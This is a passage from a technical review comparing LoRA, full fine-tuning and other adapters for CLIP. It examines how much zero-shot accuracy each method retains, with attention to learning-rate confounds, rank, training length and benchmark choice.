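| Outside benchmarks | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, Food-101, ImageNet-R |
| Pretrained accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 60.22% | 61.33% |

The November design measures target accuracy more strictly, choosing the best epoch on the validation images and computing the reported score on a separate test set. The April design used the validation images for both, which slightly inflates every run's score.

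### The April averages and why they mislead

Each figure below is an average over 20 runs, with five seeds at each of the four learning rates.

| Target dataset | Method | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 zero-shot accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 98.96% | 11.28% | 19% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% | 75% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.94% | 8.54% | 14% |
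| Pets | LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% | 96% |

On Pets, LoRA appears to learn much less than full fine-tuning and to forget almost nothing. Both impressions come largely from the averaging.

At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, LoRA reached only 19.13% on Pets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog. The model underfit because training stopped long before it had learned the task. Zanella and Ben Ayed list 89.1% on Pets for pretrained CLIP with the ViT-B/16 backbone and no further training. The April runs used a new classifier, and the low score suggests that it started from random values rather than from the text vectors.

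The learning rate was too low for the classifier to move far from that starting point. Both studies use AdamW, which, like Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The standard training split of Pets has 3,680 photographs, so 30 epochs in batches of 64 take about 1,700 steps, and at 10⁻⁶ no weight could move by more than about 0.002. Full fine-tuning has the same limit per weight, but it changes about 88 million weights at once, and their small changes add up.

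At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, LoRA hardly changes the model, so the model keeps its zero-shot accuracy. The runs at this rate lower LoRA's average target accuracy and raise its average retention, although nobody would use the resulting models. Without these runs, LoRA averages 88.0% target accuracy on Pets, almost the same as the 88.94% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's retention on Pets also depends on the learning rate. Its best target accuracy, 91.91%, came at the highest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, where its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 51.91%. Retention there was 86%, ten points below the average in the table. CIFAR-100 accuracy averaged 58.01% over all four rates, so it must have averaged 60.0% over the three lower ones, which is practically the pretrained score. Almost all of LoRA's loss of CIFAR-100 accuracy therefore came at the rate where it learned Pets best.

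Averaging also makes full fine-tuning look worse, because the grid includes learning rates that are too high for it. In a separate sweep of full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, raising the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered target accuracy from 99.30% to 98.89% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 12.71% to 2.07%. A quarter of the full fine-tuning runs in the main grid use 5 × 10⁻⁵, which nobody would choose after tuning the rate.

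Comparing each method at its own best learning rate removes most of these distortions. On Pets, full fine-tuning did best at 10⁻⁵, with 91.20% target accuracy and 5.01% on CIFAR-100. LoRA at 5 × 10⁻⁵ had slightly higher target accuracy and was ten times as accurate on CIFAR-100. For EuroSAT, Xia gives LoRA's target accuracy at the highest rate (98.83%) but no CIFAR-100 score. Two earlier runs outside the grid have both scores. LoRA reached 98.96% on EuroSAT and 47.28% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 99.30% and 9.43%. LoRA therefore kept 79% of CLIP's zero-shot CIFAR-100 accuracy and full fine-tuning kept 16%, though LoRA's target accuracy was a third of a point lower.

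Lowering the learning rate evidently recovered little of the zero-shot accuracy lost to full fine-tuning in runs as long as the April paper's. At 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning still reached 98.85% on EuroSAT, but the paper has no CIFAR-100 score for that rate. The CIFAR-100 scores at the four rates average 11.28%, so they add up to about 45 points. If the sweep's 12.71% and 2.07% are typical of the two higher rates, the two lower rates average about 15%, or a quarter of the pretrained accuracy.

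### The November results at similar accuracy

For November, Xia cut the training sets to between 1,480 and 1,880 images, trained for six epochs and chose each method's learning rate by validation accuracy. Xia added DTD (47 kinds of texture) and GTSRB (43 traffic signs) only after completing the analysis of EuroSAT and Pets, so they test whether the pattern holds on data that did not influence the analysis. The table shows means over three seeds at the chosen rates.

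| Target dataset | Method | Chosen rate | Target accuracy | Retention, CIFAR-100 | Retention, Food-101 | Retention, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
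| DTD | Full fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| DTD | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB | Full fine-tuning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| GTSRB | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

LoRA retained more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning in all 12 pairs of target dataset and outside benchmark. The standard deviation of CIFAR-100 retention across seeds was about five points at most, much smaller than the gaps between methods. LoRA also stayed ahead when Xia used seven phrasings of each class description, and at LoRA ranks of 4 and 16.

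The target accuracy a user gives up for this retention differs by dataset. On DTD, the two methods differ in target accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between seeds. LoRA's retention on CIFAR-100 is four times as high, so there is no reason to prefer full fine-tuning for DTD.

On Pets, LoRA is ahead on both measures. Neither method gains much over zero-shot CLIP, which already scores 89.1% with the slightly stronger ViT-B/16. This comparison shows how much damage full fine-tuning can do while barely improving accuracy on Pets, but it is weak evidence about tasks that CLIP does not already do well. EuroSAT and DTD are better tests for such tasks, because their zero-shot scores are 47.5% and 43.6%, according to Zanella and Ben Ayed.

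On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and LoRA 95.2%, but full fine-tuning lost more zero-shot accuracy. The fully fine-tuned model classifies about 25% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the LoRA model about 53%. A linear probe reached 85.1% on EuroSAT with no loss of zero-shot accuracy, and training only the last block of the image encoder reached 88.6% while retaining 97.1% of zero-shot accuracy. Compared with the linear probe, LoRA was 10 points more accurate on EuroSAT, but its retention was 14 points lower. Full fine-tuning added another 2 points of EuroSAT accuracy and lowered retention by another 45 points.

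LoRA is much less accurate than full fine-tuning on GTSRB, mislabeling 19% of traffic signs compared with 5%. Its retention on CIFAR-100 is higher, at 67.2% compared with 7.0%, but someone building a sign reader would not accept LoRA's error rate in exchange. The GTSRB results are the clearest evidence in either study that LoRA can retain more because it has learned the new task less well.

### How firmly the chosen rates are chosen

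On EuroSAT, retention under full fine-tuning fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest. The reported retention therefore depends heavily on which rate has the best validation accuracy, and that comparison is noisy. The EuroSAT validation set has 300 images and the Pets set has 370, so one image changes accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. At 97% accuracy on 300 images, the standard error from sampling images alone is about one point, which is enough to change which of two neighbouring learning rates scores higher.

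Runs with similar validation accuracy differed widely in retention. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation score, one retained 24.0% and another 56.9%. Among the equivalent DTD runs, one retained 23.0% and another 86.2%. Selecting runs only by validation accuracy ignores these differences, so full fine-tuning on EuroSAT could have retained more than 41.2% at about the same accuracy.

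The conclusion that LoRA retains more on EuroSAT still holds despite this objection. Full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate in the grid retained 55.0%, compared with 86.4% for LoRA at its chosen rate. A lower rate could raise the figure for full fine-tuning, but the study did not test one.

### The choice of outside benchmark

After full fine-tuning on each target dataset, the model retained less of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on the other two benchmarks. The difference was largest after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, when the model lost 59% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 16% on Food-101. The April study measured only CIFAR-100, so its figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate the loss on a more typical benchmark.

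With LoRA, by contrast, retention is nearly the same on all three benchmarks after training on Pets or DTD. After EuroSAT or GTSRB, it is far lower on CIFAR-100 than on the other two, especially after GTSRB (67.2%, against 97.6% on Food-101). One possible reason is image size. EuroSAT tiles are 64 pixels wide, many GTSRB crops are only a few dozen, and CIFAR-100 images are 32, so all of them are blurry when enlarged for the encoder. Training on such images may change how the model processes other blurry images but not sharp photographs. With only four target datasets, the pattern could be coincidence, and neither study tested this explanation.

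The Food-101 and ImageNet-R scores come from about 2,000 images each, roughly 19 per dish in Food-101 and 10 per class in ImageNet-R. That is enough to distinguish 40% accuracy from 98%, but not to rank methods that differ by a few points.

### A shared learning rate is not a shared amount of change

Xia recommends comparing fine-tuning methods at matched learning rates. This keeps LoRA from looking gentle only because it was run at a lower rate than full fine-tuning. But the same learning rate has different effects in the two methods. Full fine-tuning adds each step directly to the weight matrix W. LoRA changes W only through the product BA, and because B starts at zero and the entries of A are small, the early steps barely change W.

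*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes learning-rate sweeps on 14 language models from the Llama and Qwen families. The best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. The researchers had no adequate theoretical explanation for the ratio. The company's *LoRA Primer* says that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly. The April runs at 10⁻⁶ on Pets would give that impression.

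Tuning each method separately can also change which one scores higher. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds per method. They first followed the tenfold rule, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then tried six rates for each method on validation data, and the best rate for each was a quarter of the original. With the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference within the equivalence margin they had set in advance.

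The tenfold ratio held in that experiment, but the starting rates were wrong, and LoRA lost much more accuracy as a result. At five times its original rate, LoRA fell to 68.0% on the validation data, while full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2%. LoRA's target accuracy can therefore drop steeply when the rate is too high as well as when it is too low. These rates do not apply to CLIP, partly because Alderete and colleagues multiply the LoRA correction by 16, while Xia multiplies it by 2.

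### LoRA's best rate was always the highest one tested

In the November study, the chosen learning rate for LoRA was 10⁻⁴, the top of the grid, on all four target datasets. In April, LoRA's best rate on Pets was also the top of the grid, at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning neural networks, treats a best result near the edge of the tested range as a warning sign and recommends widening the range and running the experiment again. This warning doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, whose chosen rates were in the middle of the grid.

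The tenfold rule suggests that LoRA's best learning rate would be 10⁻⁴, the highest rate tested, on EuroSAT and DTD, where full fine-tuning did best at 10⁻⁵. On Pets and GTSRB, full fine-tuning did best at 3 × 10⁻⁵, so LoRA's best rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the highest rate tested. Zanella and Ben Ayed trained their version of LoRA for CLIP at 2 × 10⁻⁴ on every dataset, but they used rank 2 and applied LoRA to both encoders, so their rate is only a rough guide to the best rate here.

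A higher learning rate would probably have raised LoRA's target accuracy and lowered its retention of zero-shot accuracy, as in the April results on Pets, where the highest rate gave the best target accuracy and caused almost all the loss. If so, LoRA can learn more than the November table shows, and it retains less than the table shows when it learns as much as it can.

The uncertainty matters most on GTSRB, where LoRA trails by 14 points of accuracy and its best learning rate may be well above the top of the grid. LoRA's retention on CIFAR-100 is 60 points higher than full fine-tuning's, so it could lose a lot more and still be ahead. But full fine-tuning on EuroSAT lost 51 points of retention between the lowest and highest learning rates in the grid, so a large drop is possible. These runs don't show how much LoRA would retain at 94.6% accuracy on GTSRB, or whether it could reach that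 accuracy. The learning rate may not be the only obstacle, since the LoRA corrections cover only attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that LoRA in language models learns less when applied only to attention matrices than when it also covers the feed-forward layers.

A fair comparison of how each method trades target accuracy against zero-shot retention would need a wider range of learning rates. LoRA would need higher rates, because its target accuracy was still rising at the highest rate tested, and full fine-tuning would need lower ones, because its retention was still rising at the lowest.

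### Training length and the amount of data

The two studies share one setting almost exactly: full fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The model retained 21% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy in the April study and 41% in the November study. The April figure is uncertain because the paper reports CIFAR-100 accuracy as 12.71% in one table and 9.43% in another. Both tables appear to describe the same model, since they give the same score on a third dataset. With the lower accuracy, retention would be 16%.

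Training length is the most obvious difference. The November runs on EuroSAT took 300 steps, or six epochs of 50 steps each. The April paper does not give the number of training images, but EuroSAT has 27,000 images. If four-fifths of them were in the training split, its 20 epochs in batches of 64 would come to about 6,750 steps, more than 20 times as many.

The same pattern appears on Pets, where the April runs took about 1,700 steps and the November runs about 280.

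| Method and target dataset | April: rate and CIFAR-100 retention | November: rate and CIFAR-100 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, EuroSAT | 10⁻⁵, 21% (or 16%) | 10⁻⁵, 41% |
| Full fine-tuning, Pets | 10⁻⁵, 8% | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 22% |
| LoRA, Pets | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 86% | 10⁻⁴, 98% |

On Pets, the longer April runs lost more zero-shot accuracy even though they used lower learning rates. This is true of both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so LoRA retained accuracy in the November table partly because it was trained briefly on small datasets. It would probably retain less after thousands of training steps.

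The number of steps and the number of images both changed, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. More images could reduce the damage if they added variety, but extra satellite tiles from the same ten land-use classes add little that resembles the outside benchmarks. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, retention also fell when the epochs increased and the data stayed the same, so the extra steps are the more likely cause.

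Longer training raised target accuracy somewhat. Full fine-tuning on EuroSAT reached 99.30% in April and 97.2% in November, although the April figure is the best validation score from 20 epochs and the November figure was measured on test images. When accuracy is above 99%, a handful of images can decide which epoch scores best, so a late epoch may be selected by chance after the model has lost more of its zero-shot accuracy.

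The relative advantage of LoRA also grew with training length. On EuroSAT, LoRA retained twice as much zero-shot accuracy as full fine-tuning in the short November runs and five times as much in the longer April runs (47.28% against 9.43%). These ratios therefore apply only to a particular training schedule.

### What else the LoRA runs trained

In both studies, the LoRA runs also train the visual projection, which has more weights than the LoRA matrices. Full fine-tuning trains the projection too, so this does not bias the comparison between the two methods. But the LoRA runs' loss of zero-shot accuracy could come from training the projection, the LoRA matrices or both.

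LoRA with the projection frozen may keep more zero-shot accuracy than LoRA with a trained projection, or it may learn less of the new task. Testing it separately would settle this. Xia included such a configuration in November as a reference, but the paper gives no separate result for it.

### The Flowers102 scores

The April paper's zero-shot scores on Flowers102 are unusable because the pretrained baseline of 0.20% is below chance. All the Flowers102 percentages in the paper correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,020, the size of the dataset's official validation split. The pretrained model got two images right, while random guessing would average ten.

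If the cause is a mismatch between class names and label numbers, a model that recognises most flowers consistently gives the wrong number, except for classes whose names happen to match their numbers. Fine-tuned models give more scattered answers, so their accuracy would move back towards chance, as it does here. Rank-8 LoRA got eight images right and full fine-tuning got fourteen. In that case, the difference between them on this benchmark is not evidence that either method better preserves zero-shot accuracy.

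### One author and one backbone

A single author wrote both studies, and almost all their results come from ViT-B/32. The November study repeated part of its grid on ViT-B/16, but its table of chosen configurations covers only ViT-B/32. The April paper has other slips besides the Flowers102 baseline and the two CIFAR-100 scores for what seems to be one model. For a test of how widely attention spreads over the image after training on Pets, one write-up gives a p-value of 0.0028 and the other 0.0228. Both count a p-value of 0.0699 for EuroSAT target accuracy as significant.

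None of these slips affects the main CIFAR-100 averages, and the November study found the same ordering of methods with new runs, new target datasets and two more benchmarks. Xia also published the code and repeated the 48 EuroSAT and Pets runs on a different machine set-up, where the runs ranked almost identically by CIFAR-100 retention (rank correlation 0.998). But the two studies share a code repository, so an undetected error in the code they have in common could affect both.

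## Experiments that vary the rank, the type of adapter and the backbone

Almost all the LoRA runs in Xia's two studies used rank 8 and adapted the query and value matrices of one backbone. Other experiments have varied the rank, the type of adapter, the part of the network that is trained, or the backbone. LoRA keeps its lead over full fine-tuning under some of these changes but loses it at high rank.

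### Small ranks on satellite tiles

In a side experiment in the April paper, Xia trained LoRA on EuroSAT at three ranks. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 40.51% at rank 4, 47.28% at rank 8 and 39.35% at rank 16, compared with 60.22% for pretrained CLIP and 9.43% after full fine-tuning. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with rank, but each figure is for a single configuration, and one unusual run could account for the pattern.

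The experiment may also have changed the multiplier α/r along with the rank. If Xia kept α at 16, as in the main April runs, the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16. Xia's November check, in which LoRA stayed ahead, tested only ranks 4 and 16. All these ranks are much smaller than the 768 dimensions of the matrices that LoRA corrects, so they give little idea of what happens at high rank.

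### Ranks from 4 to 256 on ImageNet

*Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (Akbarian Bafghi, Bagwell and colleagues, 2025) has the widest rank sweep on CLIP. It compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at seven ranks from 4 to 256, each trained on all of ImageNet for ten epochs with the contrastive loss and AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. LoRA covered the attention and feed-forward matrices of both encoders, and the few weights outside the transformer layers were also trained.

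The paper does not name the CLIP backbone, but it is almost certainly ViT-B/16. The pretrained scores on ImageNet and its variants match those listed for ViT-B/16 in *The Geometry of Robustness*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning CLIP to resist deliberately altered images.

The outside average below covers nine benchmarks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, textures, digits, scenes, aircraft, flowers, food and pets.

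| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Outside average | Retention | Aircraft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3% | 66.8% | 100% | 24.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 52.8% | 79% | 8.5% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 80.0% | 64.9% | 97% | 19.6% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 80.8% | 64.2% | 96% | 18.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 81.3% | 62.4% | 93% | 16.5% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 81.7% | 59.5% | 89% | 15.7% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 81.8% | 51.4% | 77% | 7.7% |
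| LoRA, rank 256 | 81.6% | 37.4% | 56% | 2.1% |

The original tables also have a final "Mean" column, which averages ImageNet accuracy with the figure for the other datasets. This column is unsuitable for judging retention because a gain on ImageNet can offset a loss elsewhere. Full fine-tuning scores 67.7% and pretrained CLIP 67.6%, although full fine-tuning gains 14 points on ImageNet and loses 14 on the other datasets.

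LoRA loses zero-shot accuracy at every rank, though the loss is modest up to rank 32. Going from rank 32 to rank 128 adds only half a point on ImageNet and lowers accuracy on the outside benchmarks by 11 points. At ranks 128 and 256, LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning both on ImageNet and on the outside average. Xia tested no rank above 16, so did not see this reversal.

At rank 256 the correction is hardly low-rank. For a 512-by-512 attention matrix in the text encoder, A and B together hold 256 × 512 + 512 × 256 = 262,144 weights, exactly as many as the matrix itself. The correction may also be larger, because the paper's formula defines it as the product of A and B without the usual division by the rank. AdamW moves each entry at about the same speed whatever the rank, so a product with more terms can change the original matrix faster. If the code follows the formula, the high-rank runs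 in effect took larger steps, which would help explain how LoRA could do more damage than full fine-tuning.

The low-rank runs used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, which is probably too low for LoRA, and their ImageNet accuracy is 1 to 2.5 points lower. Some of the zero-shot accuracy they retain therefore comes from learning less.

Results also differed widely between the benchmarks in the average. At rank 32, LoRA kept 68% of CLIP's accuracy on aircraft but lost almost nothing on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 68.3% to 68.0%. In Xia's November study, full fine-tuning did the most damage on CIFAR-100. The target dataset probably explains the difference. ImageNet consists of everyday categories much like those of CIFAR-100, unlike satellite tiles and traffic signs. ImageNet also puts most passenger planes under one label, "airliner", so training on it doesn't require the model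 to distinguish the aircraft variants in the benchmark.

Caption matching lost more accuracy than classification. On MSCOCO, pretrained CLIP ranked the right caption first for 51.7% of images. That share fell to 47.1% with LoRA at rank 4, 41.4% at rank 32 and 16.1% at rank 256, and to 29.5% with full fine-tuning. Average accuracy under distribution shift, measured on five ImageNet variants, rose from 58.7% to 60.8% at rank 32 and fell below the pretrained score only at ranks 128 and 256. Testing only on those variants would therefore not reveal the loss in caption matching at rank 32.

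Raising the rank does not always have the same effect. *The Geometry of Robustness* tests ranks 16, 32 and 64 on ViT-B/32, with ImageNet as the target and training on images altered to fool the model. Accuracy on unseen classes rose slightly with rank, from 58.1% to 59.0% to 59.6%, and so did ImageNet accuracy. Training on altered images itself lowers accuracy, and the method adds two further penalties, so a higher rank may have helped the model to satisfy them all at once.

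### Switching off most of the LoRA corrections

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues ran the sweep to test a remedy, which they built on an earlier method for sharing one network among several tasks. Each LoRA correction, which they call a block, gets a trained score s, and the weight matrix becomes

W₀ + I(s ≥ τ) AB

where W₀ is the pretrained matrix, τ is a threshold, and I is 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A correction with a low score contributes nothing. Because I is a step, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary training could not adjust s. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the step when computing predictions but ignores it when computing gradients. The loss also includes λ Σ|s|, a penalty that pushes scores towards zero, so a block stays on only if it lowers the training loss by enough to pay for itself.

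The percentages of active blocks in the paper all correspond to whole numbers out of 144, which is six blocks in each of 12 layers in each of two encoders. With λ = 1, only three to nine of the 144 blocks were still active after training.

At the same rank, LoRA with this selection retained much more zero-shot accuracy. At rank 256, the outside average was 55.4% with selection and 37.4% without, and ImageNet accuracy was also higher (82.3% against 81.6%). But selective LoRA learns more slowly as rank increases, so comparing the methods at equal rank favors it. It is fairer to compare them at ranks that give about the same ImageNet accuracy, as the table does. The table also includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and trains them separately.

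| ImageNet accuracy | Ordinary LoRA, outside average | Selective LoRA, outside average | DoRA, outside average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.4–80.5% | 64.1% (rank 8) | 65.2% (rank 32) | 64.3% (rank 32) |
| 80.8–81.0% | 64.2% (rank 16) | 63.1% (rank 64) | 64.2% (rank 64) |
| 81.7–81.8% | 59.5% (rank 64) | 61.5% (rank 128) | 61.8% (rank 256) |

Selection adds at most two points on this basis, and in the middle row it does slightly worse. Plain DoRA does about as well without switching anything off, and it loses much less outside accuracy than LoRA as rank increases. At rank 256, DoRA keeps 92% of CLIP's outside accuracy and LoRA keeps 56%. Adding selection to DoRA slightly lowered the outside average at ranks 64, 128 and 256. Selective LoRA is most useful near the top of the accuracy range. At rank 256 it came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on ImageNet, which neither ordinary LoRA nor DoRA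 did at any rank, and it beat full fine-tuning by 2.6 points on the outside benchmarks.

If the corrections stay separate from the original weights, as they must when a user wants to switch between several adapters, selective LoRA at rank 256 also runs about 2.9 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Neither version adds computation once the corrections are merged into the weights.

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues concede that the method does not directly aim to reduce forgetting. It keeps the blocks that help most on the target task, and retention improves because few blocks change. They tested this on DINO, an image model without a text encoder, by training five randomly chosen blocks at rank 16 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 84.5% with the random blocks and 86.6% with the blocks the method chose, while accuracy on the pretraining images was nearly the same (86.5% against 86.8%). They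 also note that users can influence the number of active blocks by changing λ but cannot fix it in advance.

### Prompts, shared adapters and LoRA after few-shot training

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of adapters in *Complementary Subspace Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Classification*. They adapted ViT-B/16 with a few labelled ImageNet images per class and tested it on ten other datasets.

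| Method | What trains | ImageNet | Average on ten outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | Nothing | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| CoOp | Prompt vectors for the text encoder | 71.5% | 63.9% |
| CoCoOp | Prompt vectors that vary with the image | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MaPLe | Prompt vectors in both encoders | 70.7% | 66.3% |
| PromptSRC | Prompt vectors, with a penalty for forgetting | 71.3% | 65.8% |
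| MMA | Adapters shared by both encoders, upper layers only | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| LoRA (Zanella and Ben Ayed's version) | Rank-2 corrections in both encoders | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Comp-LoRA | Rank-2 corrections that avoid the strongest directions | 73.4% | 66.8% |

Comp-LoRA, Wang and colleagues' own method, uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one (its singular value). In CLIP the largest singular values fall mostly within the first 16 directions. Comp-LoRA trains its low-rank correction only in the other 496 of the 512 directions, on the theory that the strongest directions hold most of what CLIP learned in pretraining.

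In the table, LoRA's average accuracy outside ImageNet is slightly above pretrained CLIP's, which contradicts the paper's description of ordinary LoRA as suffering severely from forgetting in this setting. Only CoOp's average is below pretrained CLIP's, and every method is within three points of that baseline. Few-shot training on a dataset as broad as ImageNet evidently causes too little forgetting to distinguish the adapters. They differ more clearly in how much they learn, as both LoRA versions are about two points more accurate than the prompt methods on ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning.

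### LoRA, BitFit and attention-only tuning

An older comparison used narrower targets and so saw larger losses. Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis (2024), in *Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT*, trained ViT-B/32 on car models, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and GTSRB traffic signs, for 40 epochs each with stochastic gradient descent. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, BitFit, CLIP-Adapter and their own method, A-CLIP, which trains only the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers. A-CLIP does not limit the rank of the updates, so by the dimensions of ViT-B/32 it trains about 31 million weights, a fifth of the model.

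The outside figures below are averages over other vision benchmarks, among them CIFAR-100, textures, digits and scenes.

| Method | Cars: target | Cars: outside | SVHN: target | SVHN: outside | GTSRB: target | GTSRB: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 58.9% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 56.2% | 33.7% | 55.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 78.7% | 52.7% | 96.0% | 44.3% | 96.7% | 51.2% |
| A-CLIP | 79.1% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 53.0% | 95.7% | 54.8% |
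| BitFit | 74.0% | 45.5% | 95.2% | 16.6% | 95.2% | 28.4% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 70.6% | 50.6% | 62.8% | 52.6% | 83.3% | 47.6% |
| LoRA | 60.3% | 52.5% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 57.4% |

BitFit trains the fewest weights of the methods that changed the encoders themselves, but it reduced accuracy on other datasets by far the most. After fine-tuning on SVHN, it retained 30% of CLIP's accuracy on those datasets, compared with 79% for full fine-tuning. The cause may be BitFit's learning rate of 10⁻³, which was fifty times that of full fine-tuning.

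The figures in the LoRA row suggest that LoRA barely trained. It reached 52.9% on GTSRB, whereas Xia's LoRA runs reached 80.8% after six epochs on 40 images per class. Its learning rate was half that of full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. Niss and colleagues say that LoRA trained poorly on many of the targets, and they expect that settings which improved its target accuracy would also increase forgetting. Their interpretation of the row is more complicated than poor training: they think LoRA confines most of its changes to the part of the embedding space that belongs to the target task, which spares everything else but can also lower accuracy on the target.

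A-CLIP matched full fine-tuning to within about a point on all three targets, and its accuracy outside the target dataset was 8.8 points higher after training on SVHN and 3.5 points higher after GTSRB. But its learning rate was half that of full fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The hyperparameters came partly from earlier work, and Niss and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

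They also try to explain which targets cause the most forgetting. For each task they computed a silhouette score, which is near 0 when the image and text vectors overlap and near 1 when they form separate clusters. The higher the score, the farther the vectors have to move to line up. BitFit's losses rose with the score across the three targets. They were smallest on cars, where pretrained CLIP already does well, and largest on house numbers. Three targets are too few to establish a general rule.

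### Where the trained weights sit

Which weights change matters as well as how much they change. In the November study, Xia trained only the last block of the image encoder on EuroSAT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The encoder's weights changed more in total than under full fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵, yet retention on CIFAR-100 was 83.8% rather than 22.3%. Last-block tuning left the earlier layers unchanged, and the rest of CLIP's abilities also depend on those layers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, however, last-block tuning was nearly nine points less accurate on EuroSAT than full fine-tuning.

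Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues counted which blocks Selective LoRA kept on across their runs adapting CLIP to new tasks. Most were in the image encoder, in its later layers, and in the first of the two feed-forward matrices. Query, key and value corrections stayed on less often. They suggest that this is because the feed-forward matrices are larger and give more room for change. Xia's LoRA corrects only query and value matrices, so these counts are a further reason to suspect that confining LoRA to attention held back Xia's runs on traffic signs.

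Niss and colleagues, by contrast, mention results in which training the attention matrices of only the first few layers matched full fine-tuning on the target. They suspect, but have not tested, that accuracy outside the target would also be preserved. No study has yet compared early-layer and late-layer tuning at the same target accuracy and measured how much outside accuracy each retains.

### Backbones

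The size of the loss may also depend on which CLIP one starts from, but the published comparisons of backbones mostly measure something else.

Xia's April paper compares ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 on EuroSAT and reports target accuracy and the spread of attention over the image. Target accuracy was nearly identical on the two backbones, at 99.30% and 99.15% for full fine-tuning and 98.96% and 98.89% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning spread attention 3.6% more widely on ViT-B/16 but left it almost unchanged on ViT-B/32. Neither measure shows how much zero-shot accuracy the models retained. The November study includes 36 runs on ViT-B/16, which Xia uses to check which internal signals correlate with forgetting. On both backbones, runs whose features had moved further from the pretrained ones retained less zero-shot accuracy, but the paper does not list how much ViT-B/16 retained.

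*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) covered the most backbones. It tested ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, with a smaller replication on SigLIP, a model like CLIP whose loss scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking the captions in a batch. It measured accuracy on the target datasets after training on 1 to 16 images per class. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent beat LoRA and the other parameter-efficient methods on all three CLIP backbones. This is good evidence that the ranking on target accuracy does not depend on the backbone, but it does not show how the methods compare on zero-shot accuracy on other datasets.

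*The Geometry of Robustness* compares the same three CLIP backbones by the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when a layer's weights change. Curvature differed more than tenfold between layers in every backbone. This suggests that a weight change of the same size is riskier in some layers than in others, but curvature does not directly measure how much zero-shot accuracy is retained.

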